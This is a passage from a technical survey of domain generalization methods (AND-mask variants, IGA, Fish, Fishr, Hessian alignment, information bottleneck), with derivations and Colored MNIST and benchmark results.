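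*Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues, 2022) uses a softer rule for training a shared model across many devices that keep their data private. If a gradient component's agreement score is below the threshold τ, the rule multiplies the component by that score instead of by zero. With signs +, +, +, +, − and τ = 0.8, the score is 0.6, so the weight gets 60% of the usual update. This avoids most stalling, but the model still learns a shortcut on which the gradients disagree in sign, only more slowly.

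### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, apply a continuous mask to language models. They train a small model on a larger model's worked solutions, with each problem rewritten for mathematics, medicine, law and science. The mask multiplies each gradient component by exp(−τV), where V is its variance across the four versions. Replacing this mask with a binary AND-mask lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on each of three benchmarks.

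That result needs confirmation. Two other changes to the method also each lowered accuracy by the same amount on all three benchmarks (3.2 points for one change and 5.8 for the other), which is unusual for separate tests. The formula also depends on the scale of the gradients. At the chosen τ of 0.5, the mask halves a component only when V reaches 1.39, and gradient components in large networks are usually far smaller than that.

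Other successors do not change the gradient components. In *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, Ballas and Diou (2025) look for a better starting point. Early in training, they repeatedly shift the weights at random and keep a shift if it makes the environments' gradients more similar without raising the loss much. Ordinary training then continues from the resulting weights, so no weight is frozen.

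Their next paper questions whether agreement is enough. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, treat the K training environments as a random sample from a larger population and add random noise of variance σ² to the final weights. For a single weight, the expected excess risk over the whole population is then roughly

v/(2Kh) + σ²h/2,

where h is the average curvature and v is the variance of the environments' gradients at the best value of the weight. Reducing the disagreement v lowers the first term but not the second, which grows with curvature. Low curvature alone is no better, because it makes the first term larger for the same v.

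The paper's method, SAGE, therefore searches for flat regions of the loss and adds random noise to each update, with more when the gradients disagree. The formula applies to new environments only if they come from the same population as the training ones, so it gives no guarantee for a test environment like the one in Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

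## IGA and Fish: aligning average gradients

The AND-mask uses only the signs of the gradients, while two other methods compare the whole vectors, including their lengths. Inter-environment gradient alignment (**IGA**) penalises the variance of the environments' average gradients. **Fish** increases the inner products between these gradients, which are large when the gradients are long and point the same way.

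Let G_e be the gradient of the risk R_e at the current weights, and Ḡ the mean of these gradients over m environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, proposed IGA. In the simple form that Yuan and colleagues give, the penalty is λ times

V = (1/m) Σ_e ‖G_e − Ḡ‖² = (1/m) Σ_e ‖G_e‖² − ‖Ḡ‖².

In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) instead subtract γP from the average risk, where P is the average of G_i·G_j over all pairs of environments. Their algorithm, Fish, approximates this objective with less computation than optimizing it directly.

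Suppose a model has one weight and there are two environments. If the gradients are 3 and 1, their variance V is 1 and their product P is 3. If they are 1 and −1, V is still 1 because the gradients are just as far apart, but P is −1.

### When an invariant predictor is the best one

Koyama and Yamaguchi begin by asking why an invariant predictor should be the one with the smallest worst-case risk over all environments, a question that most of this literature omits.

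They call a feature h(X) invariant if P(Y|h(X)) is the same in every environment. Their main assumption, the controllability condition, is that every environment has a modified version, also among the possible environments, in which h(X) has the same distribution but the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once h(X) is known. For example, suppose a dog is photographed on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help predict the label.

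The proof compares the predictor based on h(X) with any rival. In the studio, the rival cannot do better, because the background is useless there. The predictor based on h(X) has the same risk in the studio as on the grass, because the dog's appearance and its relation to the label are the same in both. So whatever the invariant predictor's risk is in a given environment, the rival's risk is at least as high in some environment, and the rival's worst-case risk cannot be lower than the invariant predictor's.

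The condition depends on which environments count as possible. If every animal is photographed in its natural habitat, the background always helps, so ignoring it is a mistake. If the possible environments include complete darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer invariant, because a black picture contains no information about the label.

There may be many invariant features, some of them useless. In Colored MNIST, shape is invariant, but so is a constant. The second theorem gives a criterion for choosing among them. Suppose that some invariant feature satisfies the controllability condition, and that all invariant features are functions of a single one. Then the best predictor uses the invariant feature that has the most mutual information with the label, which is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the label. Koyama and Yamaguchi call this the **maximal invariant predictor**.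 The theorem covers nonlinear models, but it concerns the ideal problem and does not involve gradients.

### From the theorem to the penalty

To get a trainable objective, Koyama and Yamaguchi compare two small updates to a network with weights θ:

1. A step on environment e alone leads to θ − αG_e. This stands for the best predictor in that environment.
2. A step along the mean gradient leads to θ − αḠ. This stands for the predictor common to all environments.
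3. For small α, the first step lowers R_e by α‖G_e‖² and the second lowers it by αG_e·Ḡ.
4. The difference, averaged over environments, is αV.

V therefore measures how much the environments would gain from separate updates. If it is zero, they all prefer the same update.

That requirement is weaker than invariance and somewhat different from it, as the paper's linear example shows. Let X₁ cause Y, with Y = X₁ + noise, and let X₂ = eY + noise, where e differs between environments and X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. At the right predictor, X₁, the gradient for the weight on X₂ is −2e, because adding some X₂ would help by a different amount in each environment. V is therefore not zero there. It is zero only for the predictor 2X₁, where the gradient for the weight on X₁ is 2 in every environment.

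The full version of IGA corrects this by taking one more step along the mean gradient before evaluating the risk. A step of size ½ turns 2X₁ into X₁. But learning the step size made training unstable on images, so Koyama and Yamaguchi set it to zero for them, which removes the correction.

(The same example bears on a claim by Ballas and Diou, who argue that equal gradients are a necessary condition for a model to be independent of the environment. A model that predicts X₁ ignores X₂ completely, yet its gradients differ. The gradient also depends on what the model would do if its weights changed.)

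The two-bit version of Colored MNIST behaves similarly. With weight s on shape and c on colour,

V = 0.0025 · [c² + (s − 2)²].

If training minimises the average risk plus λV, shape outweighs colour once λ exceeds 20. The model then classifies 75% of test images correctly, the most that shape allows, but it also becomes overconfident, which increases its squared error. At λ = 200 the weight on shape, s, is 1.23 and the weight on colour is 0.14. As λ grows further, s approaches 2, whereas the best predictor that uses only shape has s = 0.5.

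### How IGA did

On the real Colored MNIST images, Koyama and Yamaguchi measured accuracy in the worst of ten environments with randomly chosen colour reliability. IGA reached 62.0%, IRM 59.2% and ERM 17.2%.

They also built a harder version in which some images have an extra blue channel. When blue is on, the label differs from the digit's class 75% of the time instead of 25%, so a model has to use both shape and the blue channel. The share of blue images varies between environments. IGA reached 59.4%, IRM 43.0% and ERM 17.6%, while an ideal predictor using shape alone would reach 25%. This is decent evidence that IGA can keep a useful feature whose frequency changes. A method that keeps only features with a constant distribution would discard it.

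IGA did less well on a set of small linear problems, where it was never much better than ERM. On one problem with five training environments, IGA and the AND-mask both had an error of 0.00. When a matrix mixed the inputs, the AND-mask's error rose to 0.46 while IGA's stayed at 0.00. That makes sense, because the signs of a gradient depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas a rotation doesn't change lengths or inner products. But ERM's error on the mixed version was only 0.03. On another problem, IGA had an error of 0.36, ERM 0.37 and the AND-mask 0.01.

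The practical obstacle is noise in the gradients. A gradient from a small batch differs by chance from the environment's true average gradient, and V counts that difference as disagreement. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained on all the data at every step and could not get good results with smaller batches. They say this kept them from using larger datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### One identity, two objectives

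Expanding the squared length of the summed gradients gives

‖Σ_i G_i‖² = Σ_i ‖G_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} G_i·G_j,

and therefore

Σ_{i≠j} G_i·G_j = ‖Σ_i G_i‖² − Σ_i ‖G_i‖².

One use of this is computational, since a program can get the sum over all pairs without going through the pairs.

The identity also connects the two penalties. At points where ERM could stop, the pooled gradient is zero, so the first term on the right vanishes and leaves −Σ_i ‖G_i‖², which equals −mV. Among these points, raising the inner products is therefore equivalent to lowering the variance. For example, the colour predictor in the first section had derivatives of −0.07 and +0.07, so its V is 0.0049 and its P is −0.0049.

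Elsewhere they differ. Rewriting the identity with averages gives

P = ‖Ḡ‖² − V/(m − 1).

Raising P lowers the variance, but it also favours a long pooled gradient, which means the model is on a steep slope, far from a minimum of the average risk. This term therefore opposes the ordinary loss during training. Under squared error, the term and the loss both grow with the square of the distance from the minimum, so the objective has no minimum if γ is too large. Shi and colleagues ran into exploding gradients when they optimised the objective directly, and instead used normalised inner products, which don't depend on gradient length.

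In the two-bit task, the unnormalised objective has no minimum once γ exceeds about 0.37, and for every smaller γ colour still outweighs shape. At γ = 0.3 the weights are 0.30 on shape and 0.60 on colour, almost the same as under ERM. As γ grows, the reward for steepness removes the minimum long before the variance term has any effect. So the two penalties lead to opposite solutions on this task, even though they agree at any point where ERM could stop.

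### Fish, line by line

Both penalties contain gradients, so minimising them by gradient descent takes second derivatives, which are expensive in a large network. Fish avoids these. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Copy the weights θ to θ̃.
2. Put the environments in random order.
3. For each environment in turn, draw a batch, compute the gradient at the copy's current weights, and take a step: θ̃ ← θ̃ − αg.
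4. Move the original weights part of the way to the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

Nothing here mentions an inner product. It comes from the fact that each step starts where the last one ended. With two environments, the first step leads to θ − αG₁. The second gradient, measured there, is approximately

G₂ − αH₂G₁,

where H₂ is the Hessian of R₂. After both steps, the copy has moved by

−α(G₁ + G₂) + α²H₂G₁.

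The opposite order gives α²H₁G₂ as the last term. Because the order is random, the expected movement is the average of the two:

−α(G₁ + G₂) + (α²/2)(H₂G₁ + H₁G₂).

By the product rule, H₂G₁ + H₁G₂ is the gradient of G₁·G₂. Because of the plus sign in front of this sum, the copy moves uphill on the inner product while it moves downhill on the risks. Fish never computes a Hessian, because the change in the gradient between two nearby points approximates the Hessian times the step between them.

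The expansion also shows that the effect is weak. The inner product's weight relative to the average risk is α/4, or 0.00025 for a step size of 0.001. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Fish gives up direct control of γ. They derived a version that restores it, but report that changing γ made little difference in practice.

Fish is almost the same procedure as Reptile, an earlier algorithm for learning to adapt quickly to new tasks, except that Reptile takes all its inner steps on one task. With ε = 1, Fish is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with each batch drawn from a single environment, so its effect depends on how the data are grouped.

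### Four features

Shi and colleagues illustrate the objective with four yes-or-no features and a linear model.

| Share of data | Features present: environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none | none | 0 |
| 40% | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 30% of cases, otherwise 0 |

Feature 1 has the same relation to the label in every environment. A model that uses it alone is right on 50 + 40 + 3 = 93% of examples in all of them. A model that uses both features 2 and 3 does better in training, with 50 + 40 + 7 = 97% right, because these features separate the second row from the third. Neither feature appears in the test environment, so the model gets the whole second row wrong and scores 50 + 0 + 7 = 57%.

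ERM scored 97% in training and 57% in testing. Fish and direct optimisation of the inner product both scored 93% in each. ERM gave the first feature, which is invariant, a weight of 2.8, and the second and third, which are spurious, 3.3 each. The other two methods gave these features weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so they still relied on the spurious features, but less than on the invariant one.

Shi and colleagues also use this example in the Fish paper to object to IGA. The ERM solution is optimal in each training environment separately, so every environment's gradient is zero at that solution, and so is the variance of the gradients. IGA's penalty therefore doesn't push training away from it. They say their own objective avoids this problem because it favours other solutions as long as the gradients align.

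The objection to IGA is correct, but the inner product is also zero at that solution. It can be positive only where the gradients are nonzero and more training would still lower the risk in both environments. The small weights that Fish learned look like those of a model that has not finished training. Some of its advantage here probably comes from stopping short of a full fit.

### Coloured sprites

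The larger demonstration uses images of squares and ovals. Each training environment has its own two colours, one for each shape, so colour predicts shape perfectly within it. The test images use the same colours, assigned at random. With few environments, a network can memorise which colour goes with which shape.

Shi and colleagues varied the number of environments from 5 to 50. Every method reached 100% in training.

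| Test accuracy | Fish and direct optimisation | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 environments or more | above 90% | near chance until 20 environments |
| 20 environments or more | near 100% | 95% only from 40 environments |

Reptile, with all its inner steps in one environment, stayed at 50% throughout.

In a control with ten environments, they ran Fish on batches drawn at random from the pooled data. Test accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, the same as ERM. The algorithm was otherwise identical, so the division into environments accounts for the whole gain. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it also suggests that Fish works by changing the path that training takes. When a network fits all the training data almost perfectly, every environment's gradient is close to zero, and neither penalty distinguishes a colour rule from a shape rule any longer.

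Each environment in the sprites task has a different shortcut, as in the Spirals task, but this is seldom true of real environments. On four real image datasets, the difference between Fish and its random-batch version ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, although Shi and colleagues describe the random-batch version as worse on all four.

### Many environments, and the cost

Fish did not beat ERM on the main measure for the two datasets with the most environments (wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations and product reviews by 7,676 people). Shi and colleagues call this a weakness of the whole field.

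Going through thousands of environments in each iteration would be too slow, so they sampled five or ten at a time. The 5,008 reviewers in the training set form about 12.5 million pairs, and a sample of five reviewers covers only ten of those pairs. Sparse sampling may not be the main problem, though, because raising the sample from five locations to ten or twenty left the score on the wildlife photographs unchanged.

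In the sprite experiments, Fish was about ten times faster than direct optimisation. It computes one gradient per batch, as ERM does, but it takes its steps in sequence, so it can't compute the environments' gradients in parallel. To save time on most of the large datasets, Shi and colleagues trained with ERM first and switched to Fish later. The timing of the switch could matter a lot. On tumour detection in tissue slides from several hospitals, average test accuracy was 79.1% when they switched after 10% of the data and 63.5% when they switched from a fully trained model, though results varied widely between runs in both cases.

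### Work from 2025 and 2026

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, trace a different weakness to Fish's sequential steps. When the environments differ a lot, each step pulls the copy towards the latest environment, and the angles between the update and the environments' gradients fluctuate. On Colored MNIST and PACS they found no significant improvement over ERM in how well the gradient directions agreed. (Shi and colleagues had found that the normalised inner product ended higher under Fish than under ERM, but on other datasets and with a different measure.)

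Their method trains a separate copy on each environment from the same starting weights and records how each copy's weights move. The update is the average movement plus a correction, which is a weighted mix of the copies' movements intended to raise the smallest inner product between the update and any environment's gradient. The correction's length is a fixed fraction κ of the average movement's length. The method needs no second derivatives and stays close to ERM. The main results use settings chosen with test-environment data. In one of the paper's comparisons, choosing them on training environments instead lowered average accuracy over seven datasets from 70.5% to 66.9%.

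*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that most work on the problem overlooks how some weights converge faster or generalise better than others.

Some recent papers use the same vocabulary for loss terms that don't compare environments. *RoGA* (2025), a deepfake detection method, adds the inner product of two gradients from the same environment, one at the current weights and one at slightly shifted weights. Anjum, Stockman and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms*, likewise match the gradient of a loss with that of its perturbed version. Both methods are designed to find flat regions of the loss.

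*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier that is optimal in every training environment. All the gradients are zero there, so IGA and Fish have nothing left to align, but the risks can still rise at different rates as the weights move away. For classifiers close to the optimal one, the paper bounds how much worse the excess risk can be in a test environment than in training. The leading term of the bound is proportional to the largest difference between two environments' Hessians. The bound assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the classifier's weights and that the test environment is a mixture of the training ones, which rules out Colored MNIST.

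Chen and colleagues therefore align both gradients and Hessians, using exact formulas for the network's last layer. They classify IGA, Fish and the AND-mask as matching only gradients, and Fishr as matching only Hessians.

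## Fishr: matching the variance of gradients

IGA and Fish compare the average gradients of the environments, but an average can hide disagreement among examples. Ramé, Dancette and Cord's **Fishr** compares environments by how much the gradient varies between examples within each one.

### The penalty

Let g_e,i be the gradient of the loss on a single example, number i in environment e, and let G_e be the average of these gradients. For each weight separately, Fishr computes their variance,

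v_e = (1/(n_e − 1)) Σ_i (g_e,i − G_e)²,

where n_e is the number of examples and the square applies to each component. The result is a vector with one entry per weight. The penalty measures how far these vectors differ across the m environments,

(1/m) Σ_e ‖v_e − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is their mean. Training minimises the average risk plus λ times this penalty.

Here is a model with one weight and two examples per environment:

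| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the two examples | 1 and 3 | −2 and 6 |
| Average gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 2 | 32 |

The average gradients are equal, so IGA's penalty is zero and the AND-mask doesn't block the update. But in environment B, the update lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other. Fishr's penalty is 225, because the gradient variance in each environment is 15 away from the mean variance of 17.

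### Why equal variances bring the risks together

Suppose the last layer is a logistic classifier, which turns features z into a probability ŷ = σ(w·z + b), where σ is the logistic function and the label y is 0 or 1. The loss is −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ). Its derivative with respect to ŷ is (ŷ − y)/(ŷ(1 − ŷ)), and the derivative of ŷ with respect to the bias b is ŷ(1 − ŷ). Multiplying the two gives

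∂ℓ/∂b = ŷ − y.

The gradient for the bias is therefore the prediction error. Its average square in an environment is the mean squared error there, so matching it across environments is V-REx with squared error as the risk.

(The average square is the "uncentred" variance. Fishr subtracts the squared average gradient first, which makes no difference where that average is zero.)

The gradient for the weight on feature k is (ŷ − y)z_k, so its mean square is the average squared error with each example weighted by z_k². Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr in the last layer as a "feature-adaptive" V-REx. If a feature is either present or absent, the penalty compares errors across environments on the examples that have it.

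More precisely, it compares those errors multiplied by the share of examples that have the feature, which can penalise a correct model. In the covariate-shift example from the first section, 20% of pictures in one environment and 70% in the other showed a hump, and a hump meant a camel 95% of the time in both. The correct prediction has a mean squared error of 0.0475 in each environment, so V-REx doesn't penalise it. But the gradient variance for the hump's weight is 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.0095 in one environment and 0.7 × 0.0475 = 0.033 in the other, and Fishr penalises the difference.

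### From variance to curvature

The second argument for Fishr is that matching gradient variances also matches the Hessians of the environments, at least on the diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature. The argument has three steps:

1. The Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix. The diagonal of that matrix is the average squared gradient when one draws the labels at random from the model's own predicted probabilities.
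2. The Fisher matrix is close to the "empirical" Fisher matrix, which uses the real labels instead.
3. The empirical Fisher matrix differs from the gradient covariance only by the contribution of the average gradient, which vanishes where training has converged. The diagonal of the covariance is the variance that Fishr uses.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is weak. It holds only under strong assumptions, in particular that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. They say they gave up theoretical guarantees for efficiency.

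The bias term shows how the curvature and the average squared gradient can differ. The curvature, which is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the bias, is ŷ(1 − ŷ) and doesn't depend on the label. If the true probability is 0.75 and the model predicts 0.75, both quantities are 0.1875. If the model predicts 0.95, the curvature falls to 0.0475 and the average squared gradient rises to 0.2275.

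On Colored MNIST, this discrepancy helps. Suppose one model uses only colour and assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label suggested by the colour, while another uses only shape and assigns 0.75 to the label suggested by the shape.

| | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Colour model: curvature for the bias | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Colour model: gradient variance for the bias | 0.0925 | 0.1625 |
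| Shape model: curvature for the bias | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Shape model: gradient variance for the bias | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The colour model has the same curvature in both environments, so comparing the curvatures exactly would not detect its reliance on colour. The gradient variance does detect it, because it is computed with the real labels, so Fishr works in this example because the variance is a poor approximation to the curvature.

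As evidence for the approximation, Ramé and colleagues compared the Hessian's diagonal with the gradient variances in a network trained by ERM on Colored MNIST. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.996 for all weights and above 0.9999 for the last layer. But cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it would be just as high if the variance were 27% too small in one environment and 27% too large in the other, as it is for the colour model.

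### The two parts of inconsistency

Curvature matters here because of the inconsistency score behind the AND-mask. *Fishr* extends that score to environments whose risks differ at the final weights θ*. For small ε, its version of the score is the largest value, over ordered pairs of environments A and B, of

[R_B(θ*) − R_A(θ*)] + max ½ΔᵀH_BΔ,

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians and the maximum covers all movements Δ of the weights with ½ΔᵀH_AΔ ≤ ε.

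The first part of the score is the gap in risk, which V-REx also reduces. The second part depends on curvature and, when the Hessians are diagonal, equals ε times the largest ratio of B's curvature to A's for any one weight. For example, with risks of 0.185 and 0.325, a largest ratio of 20 and an ε of 0.001, the score is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16.

Fishr's penalty fits the second part only loosely. A penalty on squared differences is the same for curvatures of 0.05 and 1 as for curvatures of 10 and 10.95, because both pairs differ by 0.95. But the first pair multiplies ε by 20, while the second multiplies it by about 1.1.

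The derivation also assumes that θ* minimises the risk in every environment at once. A shape-only model with an adjustable weight on colour doesn't satisfy this assumption, because some reliance on colour would lower the risk in both training environments. The average gradient for that weight isn't zero, so its centred and uncentred variances differ. In the two-bit task, the centred variance for the colour weight is 0.098 in one environment and 0.137 in the other, and Fishr penalises the shape-only model for the difference. A deep network can avoid this penalty in its last layer by removing colour from the features.

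### Training with Fishr

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from each environment and compute the average risk.
2. Compute the gradient of every example separately, for the last layer only, and take the variance in each environment.
3. Blend that variance into a running average, v̄_e ← γv̄_e + (1 − γ)v_e, with γ between 0.9 and 0.99.
4. If the warm-up is over, add λ times the penalty to the risk.
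5. Update all the weights in the network.

Ramé and colleagues compute the penalty from only the last layer's gradients because storing a separate gradient per example for a whole ResNet-50 took too much memory. The penalty still affects the earlier layers, since the last layer's gradients depend on the features they produce. During the warm-up, the network trains by ERM alone, so it learns useful features before the penalty starts.

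Even for the last layer, a full covariance matrix would be impractical in large tasks. A model for DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes, needs 706,905 last-layer weights, so the matrix would have about 500 billion entries. On Colored MNIST, where the full matrix was feasible, it gave 69.1% test accuracy, compared with 69.5% for the variances alone.

The running average turned out to be the most important of these choices. Ramé and colleagues measured its effect in the Colored MNIST task of DomainBed, a benchmark that uses much smaller batches than the original experiment. They added the same components to IGA for comparison. These are accuracies in the environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, with settings chosen on data from that environment:

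| Test accuracy (%) | Fishr | IGA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| With warm-up | 34.0 | 31.8 |
| With warm-up and running average | 58.9 | 50.0 |

ERM scored 28.7%, so without the last two components the penalties had almost no effect. A variance estimated from a small batch is noisy, and the two training environments differ only slightly. The running average also raised V-REx from 55.2% to 59.9%, about the same as Fishr given the spread between runs. The Fishr and IGA penalties together scored 66.3%. With settings chosen on training data instead, every version scored about 10%.

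Measurements of Fishr's overhead disagree. Ramé and colleagues report 2.7% more training time and 0.2% more memory than ERM on PACS, and 6.5% more time and 7.0% more memory on DomainNet. Chen and colleagues, who used a small vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, measured 87% more time per step on PACS and about twice the memory (14.1 GB against 6.9 GB). They caution that their times also depended on the state of the hardware. The overhead probably varies a lot with the implementation.

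### Results on Colored MNIST

For the main experiment, Ramé and colleagues kept the network and all the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM, and replaced only the penalty. The batches held 25,000 images, so the penalty needed no running average. The last column gives accuracy on test images without colour.

| Accuracy (%), mean of 10 runs | Training | Test | Grey test images |
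|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, classifier (last layer) only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, all layers except the last | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

ERM has the highest score on grey images, so its network had learned to recognise the digits. But colour overrode shape whenever an image was coloured. Fishr mainly changed the weight given to colour.

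The highest test score, 73.8%, seems to come partly from using colour in reverse. A model that used only shape would do about equally well in all three columns, but this one does worst in training, better on grey images and best in the test. Using colour in reverse helps only because the test environment happens to reverse the link between colour and label. The version that applies Fishr to all weights shows the same pattern slightly, so the classifier version's 69.5% is the safer figure.

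The measured gaps between the two training environments fell as the theory predicts:

| Squared gap between training environments | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.000041 |
| Risks | 0.010 | 0.0000038 |
| Diagonals of the Hessians | 0.29 | 0.00027 |

The difference in risk thus fell from 0.1 to about 0.002. The curvature stayed high under Fishr and was low under ERM, but ERM generalised far worse, so flatness did not predict better test accuracy here.

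Ramé and colleagues also removed the deliberate label noise, so that shape completely determined the label. Test accuracy was then 91.8% for ERM, 82.2% for IRM, and 95.3% both for V-REx and for Fishr applied to the classifier. The derivation for the bias term would suggest this tie.

### Replications and noisy environments

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, repeated the Colored MNIST experiment 100 times for each method. They recorded only results where test accuracy was below training accuracy, which excludes models that benefit from using colour in reverse. Fishr averaged 69.1%, V-REx 69.0% and IRMv1 67.5%. These runs support the earlier result for Fishr, but its lead over V-REx shrinks to 0.1 percentage points.

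They then added random noise to the images of one training environment. Even a model that uses only shape makes more errors there, so its risks and gradient variances differ between environments, and the penalties count against it. REx has the same weakness when the label noise differs between environments.

| Average test accuracy (%) on clean images | No added noise | Noise variance 0.5 | Noise variance 1 |
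|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| V-REx | 69.0 | 43.2 | 33.0 |
| Fishr | 69.1 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| ICorr | 68.3 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

ICorr is Jin and colleagues' own method. It penalises differences in how strongly the model's output varies with the label. If the model is linear, independent noise doesn't change this quantity. ICorr still lost a lot of accuracy, though less than V-REx and Fishr. Fishr had the best results when only the test images were noisy, with 60.5% at a noise variance of 0.5 compared with 56.6% for V-REx.

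An unequal mix of classes is also a problem. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, built a version of Colored MNIST in which 95% of the images in each training environment came from one class. Fishr and V-REx again tied, with test accuracies of 35.5% and 35.1%, while ERM reached 16.7%.

Do and colleagues criticise Fishr for slow progress early in training. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, Fishr's updates aligned poorly with the environments' gradients for the first few thousand steps, and later aligned about as well as ERM's. But Fishr is designed to match the variance of gradients rather than align their directions, so this result doesn't show that it fails to match the variance.

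### Matching the Hessian directly

Later methods replace the variance with better estimates of the curvature. Hemati and colleagues propose two penalties, each of which applies to the last layer and works alongside IGA's penalty on average gradients. Their Hessian bound covers two environments, and Chen and colleagues later extended it to several.

One compares the product of each environment's Hessian and its average gradient. This is fairly cheap, but the product vanishes as the gradients approach zero, so the penalty fades near the end of training. The other uses Hutchinson's method to estimate the Hessian's diagonal:

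1. Draw a random vector r whose entries are +1 or −1.
2. Multiply the Hessian by r, which a program can do without computing the whole matrix.
3. Multiply the result by r, component by component.
4. Average over many draws. The diagonal entries stay, because r_j² = 1, and the others cancel.

With 100 draws per environment, this method reached 74.0% on the Colored MNIST test, which Hemati and colleagues call near-optimal. But its training accuracy was only 61.7%, a larger gap than for any version of Fishr, so it too probably uses colour in reverse. The evidence from PACS is better. With sketches as the unseen style, accuracy was 77.0% with the gradient term alone, 79.4% with the Hessian term alone and 81.4% with both. But the method is slow. Chen and colleagues measured 7.3 seconds per step on PACS, compared with 0.68 for Fishr and 0.36 for ERM.

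Chen and colleagues avoid the sampling by using an exact formula. For one example with features x and a vector p of predicted class probabilities, the Hessian of the last layer is

(diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ (xxᵀ),

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The formula contains no label. As with the bias term, the exact Hessian has no direct information about whether the predictions are right, so the penalty on average gradients has to supply it. The matrix also grows quickly with the number of classes. On a dataset with 65 classes, the faster version of the method needed more than 75 GB of memory, and a slower version needed 13.6 GB.

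In their own runs on five datasets, with settings chosen on test-environment data, average accuracy was 69.2% for ERM, 71.2% for Fishr and 71.5% for the exact Hessian method. Much of the gain comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, the averages are 72.9%, 73.6% and 73.8%, so using the exact Hessian adds little over Fishr. When they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, Fishr had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds (86.1% against 84.6%) and MultiNLI (71.6% against 68.8%), but lower on CelebA (69.6% against 72.2%).

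*Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) keeps Fishr's less compute-intensive statistic, the variances of the last layer's gradients, but matches them between the training data and a perturbed version of it, which stands in for an unobserved environment.

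## Adding an information bottleneck to invariance

When a spurious feature causes no errors in any training environment, the penalties on risks and gradients do not discourage a predictor from using it. For such cases, Ahuja and colleagues add the information bottleneck as a second criterion. Among the predictors that do equally well in every training environment, it favors the one whose representation contains the least information about the input.

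### Fully and partially informative features

An invariant feature is **fully informative** if nothing else in the input helps predict the label once the feature is known, and **partially informative** otherwise.

A ten-class version of Colored MNIST is an example of the first kind. The label is the digit, and each digit has its own colour. In one training environment, every image has the colour that matches its digit. In the other, 90% of images do, and the rest have random colours. In the test environment, all colours are random. Colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known.

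In the original Colored MNIST, shape only partly predicts the label. Colour is a noisy copy of the final label, so it contains information about the label noise that shape does not. IRM does much better than ERM on this task but no better on the ten-class one.

A two-bit example explains the difference. Let x_inv be a fair coin flip, and let the label equal x_inv. A spurious bit x_spu equals x_inv with probability p, which varies between environments. Consider the classifiers that answer 1 when

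w_inv(x_inv − ½) + w_spu(x_spu − ½) ≥ 0.

The first term is plus or minus w_inv/2 and the second is plus or minus w_spu/2, so the prediction follows x_inv whenever w_inv is larger than |w_spu|. A classifier with weights 1 and 0.5 makes no errors for any p, so it is optimal in every environment and meets IRM's condition. Adding more environments, even infinitely many, would not rule it out.

The weight of 0.5 does harm only when x_spu takes a new value. If x_spu is 10 in a test environment, for example, the second term is 4.75 and the classifier always outputs 1. The classifier is safe from every such shift only if w_spu = 0.

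The candidates differ in entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record a random quantity. H(p) is the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p.

| The representation keeps | Entropy | In bits, at p = 0.9 | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | H(p) + log 2 | 1.47 | 0 |
| x_inv only | log 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x_spu only | log 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

Of the two representations that allow zero error, the one containing only x_inv has lower entropy. In this example, preferring low entropy therefore selects the right predictor without any invariance condition.

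### When compression picks the wrong feature

Now let the label be the exclusive-or of two fair bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), flipped with probability 0.25. A spurious bit copies the label, with an error rate of 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. The two true bits have an entropy of 2 bits and predict the label with an error of 0.25. The spurious bit has an entropy of 1 bit and a lower error, so compression adds to its advantage. An invariance condition rules the spurious bit out, because the label matches it at different rates in the two environments.

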